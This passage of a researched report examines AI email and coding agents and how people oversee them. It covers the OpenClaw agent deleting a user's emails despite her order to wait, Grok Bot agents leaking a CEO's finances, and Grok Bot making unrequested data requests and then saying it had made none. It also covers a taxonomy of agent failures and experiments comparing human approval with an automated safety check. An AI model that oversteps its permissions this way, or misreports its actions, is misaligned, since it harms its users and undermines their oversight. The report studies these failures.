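The trial would have missed most of this effect. If Copilot users had sent everyone longer or more frequent messages, workers with and without licences would both have received them, so comparing the two groups would not have shown the extra reading. Few of the workers' colleagues had Copilot, whereas ActivTrak reports that 80% of employees now use AI tools. If people now get through each email faster but receive more of them, both sets of figures could be partly right, though ActivTrak's method can't separate the extra messages from promotions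 and changes in recording. An experiment that randomly gave AI to whole firms rather than to individuals could separate them.

The two sources also report opposite changes in focus. ActivTrak reported that AI users' focused time fell by 23 minutes a day, or nearly two hours over a five-day week, while workers offered Copilot in the trial gained 1.4 hours of concentration time a week. Different definitions may explain some of this conflict, since the trial's measure uses only Outlook data and an increase in chat would not affect it.

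ActivTrak has a commercial interest too, since it benefits when employers decide they need to monitor how AI affects work. The trial is much better evidence on the narrower question of whether an assistant reduces the email time of the person who has it. It offers little evidence about what happens to everyone's email once nearly everyone has an assistant.

### What the recipient can infer

Hours in Outlook also don't measure what recipients think of a message. In the opinion article *The strangeness of writing e-mails for AI agents instead of human colleagues*, Rodriguez Louro, a linguist at the University of Western Australia, describes colleagues who used to misspell their own names and now send long, well-organised emails with flawless punctuation. Good prose is weaker evidence than it used to be that the sender took trouble over a message, because software can now produce it in seconds.

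This probably matters more for some messages than for others. A supplier who asks about Thursday's delivery wants a correct answer and has little reason to care who phrased it. An employee who receives praise or an apology from her manager may care a great deal, because she also wants to know whether the manager thought about her work. If she suspects Copilot wrote the message, she can't tell whether the manager chose the words or merely approved them.

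### Agents as first readers

An assistant that sorts and summarises a mailbox can also affect whether its user sees a message. Rodriguez Louro argues that many emails now have two audiences, the colleague and the software that may read the message first. She draws on "audience design", the idea that people adjust their language to whoever is listening. The researcher Allan Bell introduced the term in 1984 after finding that New Zealand newsreaders pronounced some sounds differently for different radio stations. But the sender of an email often can't tell whether an agent will read it before the recipient does.

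She concludes from her informal tests of Copilot that summaries tend to keep explicit details, such as a date, a task and a responsible person, and to lose requests that depend on hints or shared history. For example, an agent can turn a request for the ethics amendment by Friday 4 December into a task, but it may overlook a remark that it would be great to get the ethics stuff sorted. She advises people to give exact dates, put deadlines in the body of the email and open with their own summary.

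She worries that this advice disadvantages some people more than others. A junior employee may soften a request out of respect for a senior colleague, and in some cultures being polite means being indirect. If an agent ranks messages by how plainly they state a task, it will put these people's emails at the bottom of the list. Recipients may never learn that they have been neglecting the most deferential people who write to them.

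These tests are suggestive at best, because Rodriguez Louro gives no error rates and does not compare Copilot with human readers, who also miss hints, especially in a full inbox. Language models can often interpret indirect requests correctly, so the problem may lie in how a particular product ranks and shortens messages, which its maker could change. A fairly cheap test would be to send the same request in direct and indirect forms to many mailboxes and count how often each version reaches the recipient.

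In *Blame My AI Agent*, a half-joking opinion piece, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) predicts that "my AI agent didn't flag this" will become a common excuse for not replying to email. He uses agents from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to summarise his inbox each morning, and one of them keeps a checklist of the messages that need an answer. He refuses to let them write for him because he wants to know what they are telling people in his name and what he is agreeing to, and because he finds reviewing their drafts tedious.

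Siegler still decides what to say, but he leaves much of the choice of whom to answer to the agents. At first he didn't trust them and kept checking the inbox himself. After a few months he felt comfortable leaving it to them because they seemed good at picking out what mattered. This resembles the pattern Endsley predicts, in which people overseeing a system that appears reliable become less likely to notice when it fails. His confidence is weak evidence that the agents are accurate, since someone who no longer reads the inbox doesn't see the messages they miss.

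A permission prompt would not help with this kind of mistake. An agent can ask before it sends a message, but when it passes over an incoming email, there is no action to approve. The sender may write again or may assume the silence was deliberate. Siegler could estimate how often this happens by regularly reading a random sample of the emails his agents did not flag, though this would take some of the time they save him.

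## Email agents that act: the deleted inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue wrote on X that an AI agent had deleted many of her emails after she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue is a director of alignment at Meta, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, browse the web, run commands and send messages.

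### What Yue reported

For weeks, Yue had let the agent manage a test inbox, where a mistake would do little harm, and it had done well. She then connected it to her real inbox, which was much larger. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to check the inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails. Yue messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued, so she ran to the Mac mini, the small desktop computer running it, and stopped it there. She later called the episode a "rookie mistake" (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*).

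This account rests on Yue's own posts. The press reports repeat it, and *Summer Yue*, an entry in the public AI Incident Database, attributes the main claims to her. The reports differ on how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly and Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, put the number at more than 200, while Goldman writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox. The smaller figure is easier to believe, because an inbox big enough to cause the failure Yue described would probably hold far more than 200 messages. According to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*, the agent archived some of the emails, and archived messages stay in the account. Email services also tend to keep deleted messages for a few weeks, so the permanent loss may have been small.

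Yue had no obvious reason to invent a story that embarrassed her in her own field, and she saw the deletions happen. Her explanation of why they happened deserves less confidence because she inferred it.

### Context compaction

A language model has no record of a conversation except the text it receives. Each time an agent chooses its next step, the software gives the model the user's instructions, the agent's own messages and the contents of the emails it has opened. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, a limit called the context window. When the text nears this limit, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a process called context compaction. The agent then continues without anything the summary left out.

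Yue blamed compaction for the deletions. She said the large inbox filled the agent's context window, and the summary made during compaction left out her instruction to wait. The summary presumably kept the rest of the task, since the agent went on clearing out the inbox.

If Yue was right, testing the agent on a small inbox could not have shown her whether it would keep her instruction after compaction, however long she ran the test. Each good week still gave her another reason to trust the agent. Suppose the context window holds 150,000 words and the average email has 300. A test inbox of 40 emails would take up only 12,000 words, so the software would never need to summarise anything, but 500 emails would fill the window.

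The model may instead have broken the instruction while it was still in the text it received. Models sometimes do this, and a longer job gives them more chances to do so. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over twenty steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all twenty steps right is about 36% (0.95^20). To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to check whether the instruction was still in the text the model received just before the first deletion.

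Yue's screenshots show the agent acknowledging that it had violated her instructions, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. That acknowledgment would not establish what went wrong, because a model can write a convincing admission just from reading the user's complaint, even with no record of the error.

### Rules in the conversation and permissions in the software

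Yue's instruction was a sentence in a conversation, so it worked only as long as the model received and followed it. An email service can enforce permissions without relying on the model. If it lets a program read messages but not change them, it will refuse any request to delete them. Compaction can't remove this restriction because it isn't part of the agent's text. With read-only access, Yue's agent could at worst have given her a bad list of suggestions.

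Narrower access would have been less convenient, because Yue would have had to delete the emails herself or give the agent wider access after reading its list. The software could also have held each deletion until she approved it, but she would then have had to answer a lot of permission prompts.

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, prefers to have a second agent grant or refuse permissions to the first, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*. A second agent with its own copy of the rules could retain them even if the first agent lost them when its text was shortened. But the second agent would also be a model interpreting instructions, so it could mistakenly allow a change that a read-only setting would block.

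Permissions are also too crude for much of what people want from an email agent. A service can block all deletions, but it has no setting for "delete only the newsletters I won't miss". Users have to put such an instruction into words, which the model then has to interpret. It makes sense to use permissions to block actions the user could not tolerate, and instructions for the rest.

### How much control Yue had

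Yue was nominally a human in the loop, because the agent was supposed to wait for her decision. Once it stopped following that instruction, it chose which emails to delete without her. Nobody had turned on auto-approve or changed any other setting, so there was no obvious moment when she lost control over the deletions.

She saw the deletions and intervened, but only after they had begun. To prevent them, she would have needed to know that the agent was no longer working from her instruction, which someone reading a chat on her phone has little reason to suspect.

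Yue had no good way to stop the agent remotely. A message telling an agent to stop is more text for the model to process, and the software may not deliver it until the current series of actions has finished. Her messages may have failed for that reason, or the model may have processed them and continued anyway. Shutting down the program works in either case, but Yue had to be near the computer to do it. If she had been on a train, the agent might have gone through the whole inbox. A purchasing clerk whose agent runs on a distant server would have no nearby computer to shut down.

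Yue caught the error only after the agent had deleted more than 200 emails. One incident can't show how often people catch such errors or how often agents make them. Bret Greenstein, a consultant, told Goldman about an agent that arranged by email for a cleaner to collect his clothes, then checked the pickup through his doorbell camera. Nobody has counted how many errands like this go well for each inbox an agent deletes. Smaller mistakes are also less likely to become public, because if an agent wrongly deleted three emails a week, its owner might never notice.

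### Regret over a good result

Yue's agent did something she had forbidden, but people can also be unhappy with an agent that has done roughly what they asked. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied this reaction and introduced the term "delegation regret" for it. In the study, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, with invented documents and a test email account. All the students had used ChatGPT before, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent.

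After each task, the students rated seven things from 1 to 5: how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it, how much supervision it needed, how useful it was, how well they understood beforehand what it would do, how much they wanted it to ask first, and how much they wanted to check the result. The table gives the average ratings for three of these.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
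|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check a final assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted the agent to ask before acting much more for the email task than for any other, and they trusted it significantly less on that task than on three of the other four. The agent had sent the email without showing it to them, and all 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task. Most still thought the email itself was adequate or good.

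One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review in case there was something to add or leave out. So students could regret what an agent did even when it had followed their instructions. People may type a broader instruction than they intend, and may not notice until they see the result. In the scheduling task, eight students had no complaint about the schedule but were surprised that the agent had also saved a file to their folder without mentioning it.

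The importance of a task did not explain the pattern. The assignment check had the highest stakes of the five tasks, yet students were content to let the agent do it. The agent only told them which file to submit, so they could check its answer before acting, whereas the email had already been sent. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to someone else, but they acknowledge that their five tasks can't separate the effects of these two features from each other or from the awkwardness of writing to a professor. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect a weaker result.

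The study measured what students said they wanted, but did not test whether asking first would have helped. Fifteen of the 20 asked for better previews, but the study did not test whether they would notice a mistake in one. They also dealt with only a single email in a session of about 45 minutes. Almost anyone will want to review one message to a professor, but a clerk with eighty messages to suppliers may be less willing to review each one by the afternoon.

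### What users complain about

A study of twenty students can show that delegation regret exists, but it is too small to show the range of things that go wrong. To study that range, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and the Georgia Institute of Technology, collected 163,487 Reddit posts for *Babysitting AI Agents*. The posts were published between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight communities that discuss AI. The researchers looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect or want, and excluded general complaints and tasks that were simply too hard for the agent.

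The researchers drew up a first list of failure types from 120 posts. They then used a language model to search larger samples for types they had missed, reviewed its suggestions themselves and ended up with 23 categories in seven groups. A model also sorted the full collection and found 6,623 failures across 4,367 posts.

| Group | Categories | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 3 | 29.0% | Runs on without making progress |
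| Adherence | 4 | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 4 | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took |
| Limits of autonomy | 6 | 15.7% | Takes a serious step without asking |
| Social norms | 4 | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should |
| Exposure of information | 1 | 2.5% | Reveals private data to the wrong people |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1 | 1.9% | Marks a customer's problem as solved when it isn't |

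Yue's case would fit under ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0% of the failures) or taking a serious step without asking (4.2%). Users complained much less often about agents that asked too much (1.2%).

About 2.7% of the posts in the collection describe failures, but this is not a failure rate for agents, because it counts posts rather than tasks and people are more likely to write about a disaster than about a task that went normally. The model that sorted the posts also missed some failures. When the researchers compared it with human readers on 95 posts, its labels were right about 95% of the time, but it missed about a third of the failures that the readers found.

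The sample is also weak evidence about email, because most of the active communities were about programming or running models on one's own computer. Two of them supplied 57% of the posts. The researchers looked for communities about writing and administrative work, but those had fewer than 100 members each and were mostly inactive. The 23 categories are therefore a useful list of what can go wrong, while the percentages show what technical users chose to complain about.

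Complaints about agents not following instructions fell from 31% to 21% of the total over the eighteen months, while complaints about agents that wasted resources or didn't stop properly rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that people have responded by giving them bigger jobs. If so, Yue's problem may persist as models improve, because bigger jobs fill the context window more often and a model can't follow an instruction that is no longer in it.

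### The failures people expect to miss

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people who often delegate to agents. Each read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories, said whether they had experienced that kind of failure, and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. The failures people considered more serious were generally the ones they thought were harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control as most serious, at 4.24 out of 5, followed by exposing information, at 4.14. Taking a serious step without asking was also among the failures they rated as serious and hard to notice.

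These ratings reflect how easily people thought they would notice a failure, and the survey didn't measure how often anyone did. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and many were imagining failures they had never encountered. Only one of the 14 people who rated exposure of information had experienced it. People who had experienced a failure rated it less serious and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the correlation, because people may fear rare failures more and assume they would miss them.

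The survey also has a bias in the other direction. It probably makes hidden failures look rarer than they are, because people can report only the failures they noticed. Someone whose agent skipped a security check without her noticing would say this had never happened to her, and those who do report such failures will tend to be people who met an obvious case. Memory causes a similar problem with the failures people do notice. Only 36 of the 73 respondents gave a specific example when asked to describe a failure before they saw any scenarios. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, though 13 of the 16 people who later rated that category said they had experienced it.

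The participants were also unusual users. The researchers chose them for their experience with agents, and about 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research. An office worker using her first email agent would probably notice less.

Participants also said how they would prevent each failure from happening again. The most common answer was to change the instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term remedies suggested by people who had experienced the failure. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions. Mittal and colleagues regard the people who had experienced a failure as more pragmatic, and rewording an instruction is quick. But Yue had already given a clear instruction, and a better one would not have helped if compaction removed it.

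### Bank balances in the company Slack

Permissions can also fail when a user gives them to several agents that can work together. In October 2026, the startup chief executive Shane Mac disclosed that an agent had posted his personal finances in his company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. He used Grok Bot, an agent product from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). According to *Personal AI agents are great*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, he had given one agent, "Personal CFO", read-only access to his bank accounts and another, "Chief of Staff", access to the company's Slack.

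Mac had used such an agent since August without trouble. Then an employee sent him a screenshot of a Slack message that the agent had posted under his name, listing his account balances, the costs of a building project and his recurring bills. Other executives could read it for about two hours, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agent offered to delete the post when Mac complained. Deleting it could not undo the disclosure, because his colleagues had already read it.

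Mac thought he had withheld the permission that mattered, because the finance agent had no access to Slack. But Heute reports that the two agents could communicate with each other, and *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that they shared one cloud computer. One agent could read the balances and the other could post messages, so together they could post the balances to Slack, which Mac had allowed neither to do alone. Read-only access would have stopped the finance agent from moving his money, but it did not limit where the information went.

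The explanations of the mistake conflict. Mac wrote that the agent had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly", and Mint reports that it confused chat groups with similar names. But Heute quotes Mac as saying that nobody had asked for the post, and suggests that the "CFO" label made the executives' channel seem appropriate. Clearer wording might have prevented the post, but only if there was an instruction to reword. Mac said the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

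Software checks can also fail to cover everything a single agent does. Mint describes a shopper, Annica Benning, whose agent normally sends her a link to approve before it buys anything with a credit card. The agent used store credit to buy a bikini that she says she never approved. She believes the approval step covered only cards.

A software barrier did hold in a later case involving Grok Bot. In November 2026, the security company NewCore reported that two of its employees' agents had made 31 requests for company data over five days that nobody had asked for, some while the owner's laptop was closed. NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) describes how one employee turned down the agent's offers of regular check-ins four times in an afternoon, and the agent said it would stop offering. The next morning it tried every application it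 had ever been connected to. When the employee asked, it said it had made no requests.

xAI told NewCore that the requests came from a built-in feature that checks a user's accounts in the background, so the employee's refusals may never have applied to it, rather than having been lost. According to UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*, xAI later let administrators turn the feature off, but left it on by default. Agents that only read email also carry some risk, because hostile emails can misdirect them.

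None of the 31 requests reached any data, because NewCore routes its agents through a gateway that holds each request until the owner approves it. The gateway rejects any request that nobody approves within three minutes, so it blocked requests even while the owners slept. It would not have stopped a request that an owner approved without reading. The agents were also trying to read data rather than delete it, and NewCore sells the gateway, so it had an interest in publicising the result.

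## Approving each action: permission prompts in Claude Code

The best measurements of people approving an AI agent's actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. With permission prompts turned on, a programmer allows or refuses each command and each change to a file, much like the purchasing clerk at the third level. According to Anthropic, people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which is plenty of time to form habits.

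In August 2026, Anthropic stopped making these prompts the default and moved most approval decisions to an automated check. In October it announced that most of its other apps would make the same change, so findings about programmers are now shaping tools for office work.

### Replacing the approver

Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). This was cautious, but users could not start a large task and walk away, and some programmers turned the prompts off. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* the same day. Recent versions start in auto mode on other plans too, according to Anthropic's *Choose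 a permission mode*.

The check is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own files and systems. When it blocks something, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user to approve each action. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public website instead. The check blocked this and prompted the user for a decision.

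Auto mode is therefore a form of auto-approve in which a machine takes over the programmer's role as approver. The programmer goes from approving actions herself (being "in the loop") to, at most, monitoring the agent as it works (being "on the loop").

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported 93%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these high rates don't prove that users are careless. The rate may have risen because users read less, because the models make fewer bad proposals, or because the mix of users has changed.

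Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans. Anthropic treats the contrast with single commands as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is probably part of the explanation, but a plan also contains many choices to object to, and rejecting it is a natural way to ask for a different version. There is little to object to in a command that lists the files in a folder. The difference still matters for human agency, because rejecting a plan changes what the agent will do, while refusing one command may only change how the agent does it.

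Users' settings are better evidence that people find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the software not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

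The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users had not already removed. These should be less routine than the removed ones, which makes such a high rate a little more worrying. But the people who kept their prompts may be the more careful users.

### Approving less and interrupting more

In February 2026, before auto mode existed, Anthropic published data on how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

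The figures could mean that users gradually check the agent's work less, as Endsley's automation conundrum predicts. Anthropic interprets them as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users who approve each step rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions counts against the idea that experienced users have stopped paying attention, but an interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught an error. When Claude classified the reasons for a large sample of interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. An interruption can also come too late, as Yue's did when her agent was deleting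 her inbox.

Counting interruptions per turn is also a problem, because longer turns offer more opportunities to interrupt. If experienced users give Claude jobs that run twice as long, they could interrupt twice as many turns while paying no more attention per minute. The increases in auto-approval and interruption may also come from different people, since some could auto-approve everything and never look while others approve step by step and interrupt often. Anthropic could help clarify this by reporting how often people interrupt within auto-approved sessions.

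Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. About 35% of these stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and 11% asked for approval or confirmation. Choosing between approaches gives the user more to decide than answering yes or no, although the agent still writes the options. This form of oversight works only if the agent stops to ask when it should.

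### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that directly measured how often people catch a bad action. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. They answered permission prompts as they worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

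Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. When Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, it blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved and allowed six that a person had refused.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
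| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone caught 89.0% of the dangerous commands. Requiring approval from both the check and the person would have blocked 943 of them, or 89.6%. Adding the person would therefore have improved detection by about half a percentage point, but she would have had to answer every prompt in the session.

This is less than two independent reviewers would achieve. People caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. Some commands probably looked harmless to both people and the check. Anthropic's article does not give the number of different commands in the experiment, so a few unusual ones could account for much of this pattern.

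The calculation also assumes that the person sees every prompt. If the check handled the routine actions and passed on only the doubtful ones, she would have far fewer to read and might read them better. But fewer prompts alone would not be enough. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. At that rate, they would have caught around 20 of the 116 that the check missed, bringing the combined total to only about 91%.

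After 50 or more prompts, the testers' refusal rate had fallen to about 5%. This looks like approval fatigue, which would set in well before the clerk finished her eighty messages a day. But some of the decline may occur because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Hasty testers could then be overrepresented among the later responses, unless the research company chose at random when to test each person.

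The low starting point is harder to explain by tiredness, because five out of six testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. They may not have read it, may not have understood it, or may have assumed that the agent had a good reason, which would be automation bias.

### How far to trust the comparison

The testers had nothing to lose, because they were not working on their own code. A programmer looking at her company's customer database would presumably refuse more often. Knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful, but probably not enough to make up fully for the lack of stakes. It is also unclear how much they knew about programming. Anthropic's article calls them testers, while the caption on its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them developers. An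 experienced developer might recognise a destructive command that a tester would miss.

For these reasons, 13.6% is probably too low for a professional working on something she cares about. But she would need more than six times that figure to match the check, so the finding that the check did better is much more reliable than the estimate of how much better it did.

The comparison leaves out false alarms. A check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones, but it would have been useless because it would also have blocked the safe ones. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, but that figure doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones. If too many blocks are mistaken, users will have a reason to turn off this check too.

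Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people leave it running for longer. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also chose which safety tests to commission and publish. An outside company, the British AI safety firm Apollo Research, tested the check with deliberately hostile cases. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

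Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, but only those that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

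This could produce a difference where none exists. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm. If the safety system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions will be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. The system might flag more auto sessions if, for instance, it also responds to blocked attempts. People also have reasons for choosing a mode. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where a mistake is likely to do more damage. The experiment is therefore much better evidence than this comparison.

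Willison accepts that an automated check is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but objects that 11% of dangerous commands still got through. How much this matters depends on how often an agent proposes a dangerous command. If it proposed one a month, the check would miss about one a year, while a reviewer who performed like the average tester would miss about ten.

Willison is more worried about hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. A company that Anthropic commissioned found no successful attacks of this kind on Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but he wants more independent confirmation. He would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that it can do little harm even when a check fails. Read-only access would have had the same advantage for Yue.

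Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic still advises people to review high-risk changes themselves, such as changes to critical infrastructure. Anthropic's own experiment found that people miss six out of seven dangerous commands, but it tested only people clicking through many prompts in a row. Reviewing one major change a week may be a different activity, which would make the advice consistent with that result.

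### What programmers say they do

Programmers describe themselves as more careful than the experiment suggests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default, with some choosing more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

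The survey covered different people using various products, so it does not directly contradict the experiment. The volunteers may also have had unusually strong views about permissions. But someone can read a request carefully and still fail to see what approving it will do, and Endsley's evidence suggests people are poor judges of how much they notice. Salerno and colleagues think a third is probably an underestimate of the share whose attention has slipped.

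About 77% of respondents said they look more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 64% said they do when a request is unexpected. Checking selectively is a sensible way to handle a long series of prompts, but it relies on dangerous requests looking unusual. It may also explain how people can feel careful while approving nearly everything.

Time pressure makes the problem worse. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Another said that paying attention to each request was exhausting. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a preference, because a person who has clicked "allow" fifty times may only be tired or in a hurry. An agent that learned from the clerk's clicks might infer that she wants every delivery date accepted,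 when she had stopped reading the requests.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with the task. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits behind those refusals. Users often want the agent to find another way, but a permission prompt doesn't let them say whether they are rejecting only that way of doing something or don't want it done at all.

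Nearly 59% of the programmers said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, whereas Wheeler's respondents were fairly willing to delegate communication. The programmers were thinking mainly of coding agents, which seldom need a mailbox, so their answers may have little bearing on email assistants. They may also have seen more agents go wrong than Wheeler's respondents had.

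### When files are lost

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files or being open to such misuse. User review was a factor in 105 reports, the model in 168 and the software around it in 218. Many reports had more than one cause.

In 80 of the 105 reports, the user had turned on auto-approve, so nobody was reviewing the actions. In 31, the prompt did not include enough information for the user to decide. Six reports fell into both groups. A prompt usually shows a command but not what it will do to the files. This is a little like asking the clerk to approve "send reply to supplier" without showing her the reply, when paying closer attention would not help her much.

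Neither group includes users who received a clear prompt and clicked without reading it. Such cases surely exist, but people may be reluctant to admit to them in public or may not remember the click. The reports also can't show whether auto-approve is more dangerous than approving by hand, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong. Almost all of them date from before auto mode, when turning off the prompts generally meant that no second model checked the agent's actions.

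Of the losses whose outcome was known, 40% were at least partly permanent. In 28 reports, an instruction had dropped out of the agent's text during a long session, which Yue suspected had happened in her case.

### Whether the change has reached email

In a note added to its August article on 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in "most Claude apps" on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It did not name the apps. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), which run to 12 November, do not mention the change. They also omit the August change to Claude Code, which did happen, so the omission is only weak evidence that the later change did not take place.

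At least one tool for office work does use the automated check by default. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, the browser side panel for Cowork starts with automatic approval, and users can switch to approving each action or to having no check at all. The guide is undated, so this default may be older than the October announcement.

The purchasing clerk needs to know whether Claude still requires approval before it sends an email. Since July, Claude has been able to send and organise messages and manage calendars in Microsoft 365, if an administrator allows it. In August, Kylon's *Claude can now send Gmail replies, while Cowork expands to paid plans* reported that Claude needed approval by default for each message it sent through Gmail, and that a company's account owner decided whether staff could turn this requirement off. Anthropic has not made clear whether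 the October change affected the requirement.

Anthropic kept the permission prompt for email in Claude Duet, another product it launched that week. Duet checks a user's connected accounts every few hours and starts work without being asked. But according to Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked?*, it shows the user any message, payment, signature or deletion and waits for approval. Anthropic therefore seems to consider some actions unsuitable for automatic approval, at least in an early product.

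There are good reasons to doubt that the 89% would carry over to email. A programmer can often recover an earlier version of a file, but an email to a supplier leaves the firm and can't be undone. A check that blocked all such actions would block every one of the clerk's replies. To be useful, it would have to judge their content, and a bad reply rarely looks dangerous. For example, a reply offering a Friday slot that the warehouse doesn't have can be polite, relevant and within the agent's permissions. The clerk might notice this error even if the check didn't detect it. The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, so it did not test the kind of knowledge that an experienced worker could add.

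The clerk could instead write down in advance which replies need her approval. Anthropic now offers something similar for code. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes agents that review finished changes and approve those that a team's written policy allows, while a person approves the rest. Anthropic advises most customers to start in an observe-only mode, in which the agent's approval is not yet required. This would let a team compare the agent's decisions with its own before relying on the agent.

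A study by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, suggests that people find written policies hard to use well, although in principle these give them more agency than a series of prompts does. In the study, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The rules that participants wrote themselves stopped fewer actions that went too far than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants chose "ask" for most of their rules, which sent the decision back to a permission prompt, and people then approved most of the actions that went too far.

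## Marketing: advertising campaigns run by agents

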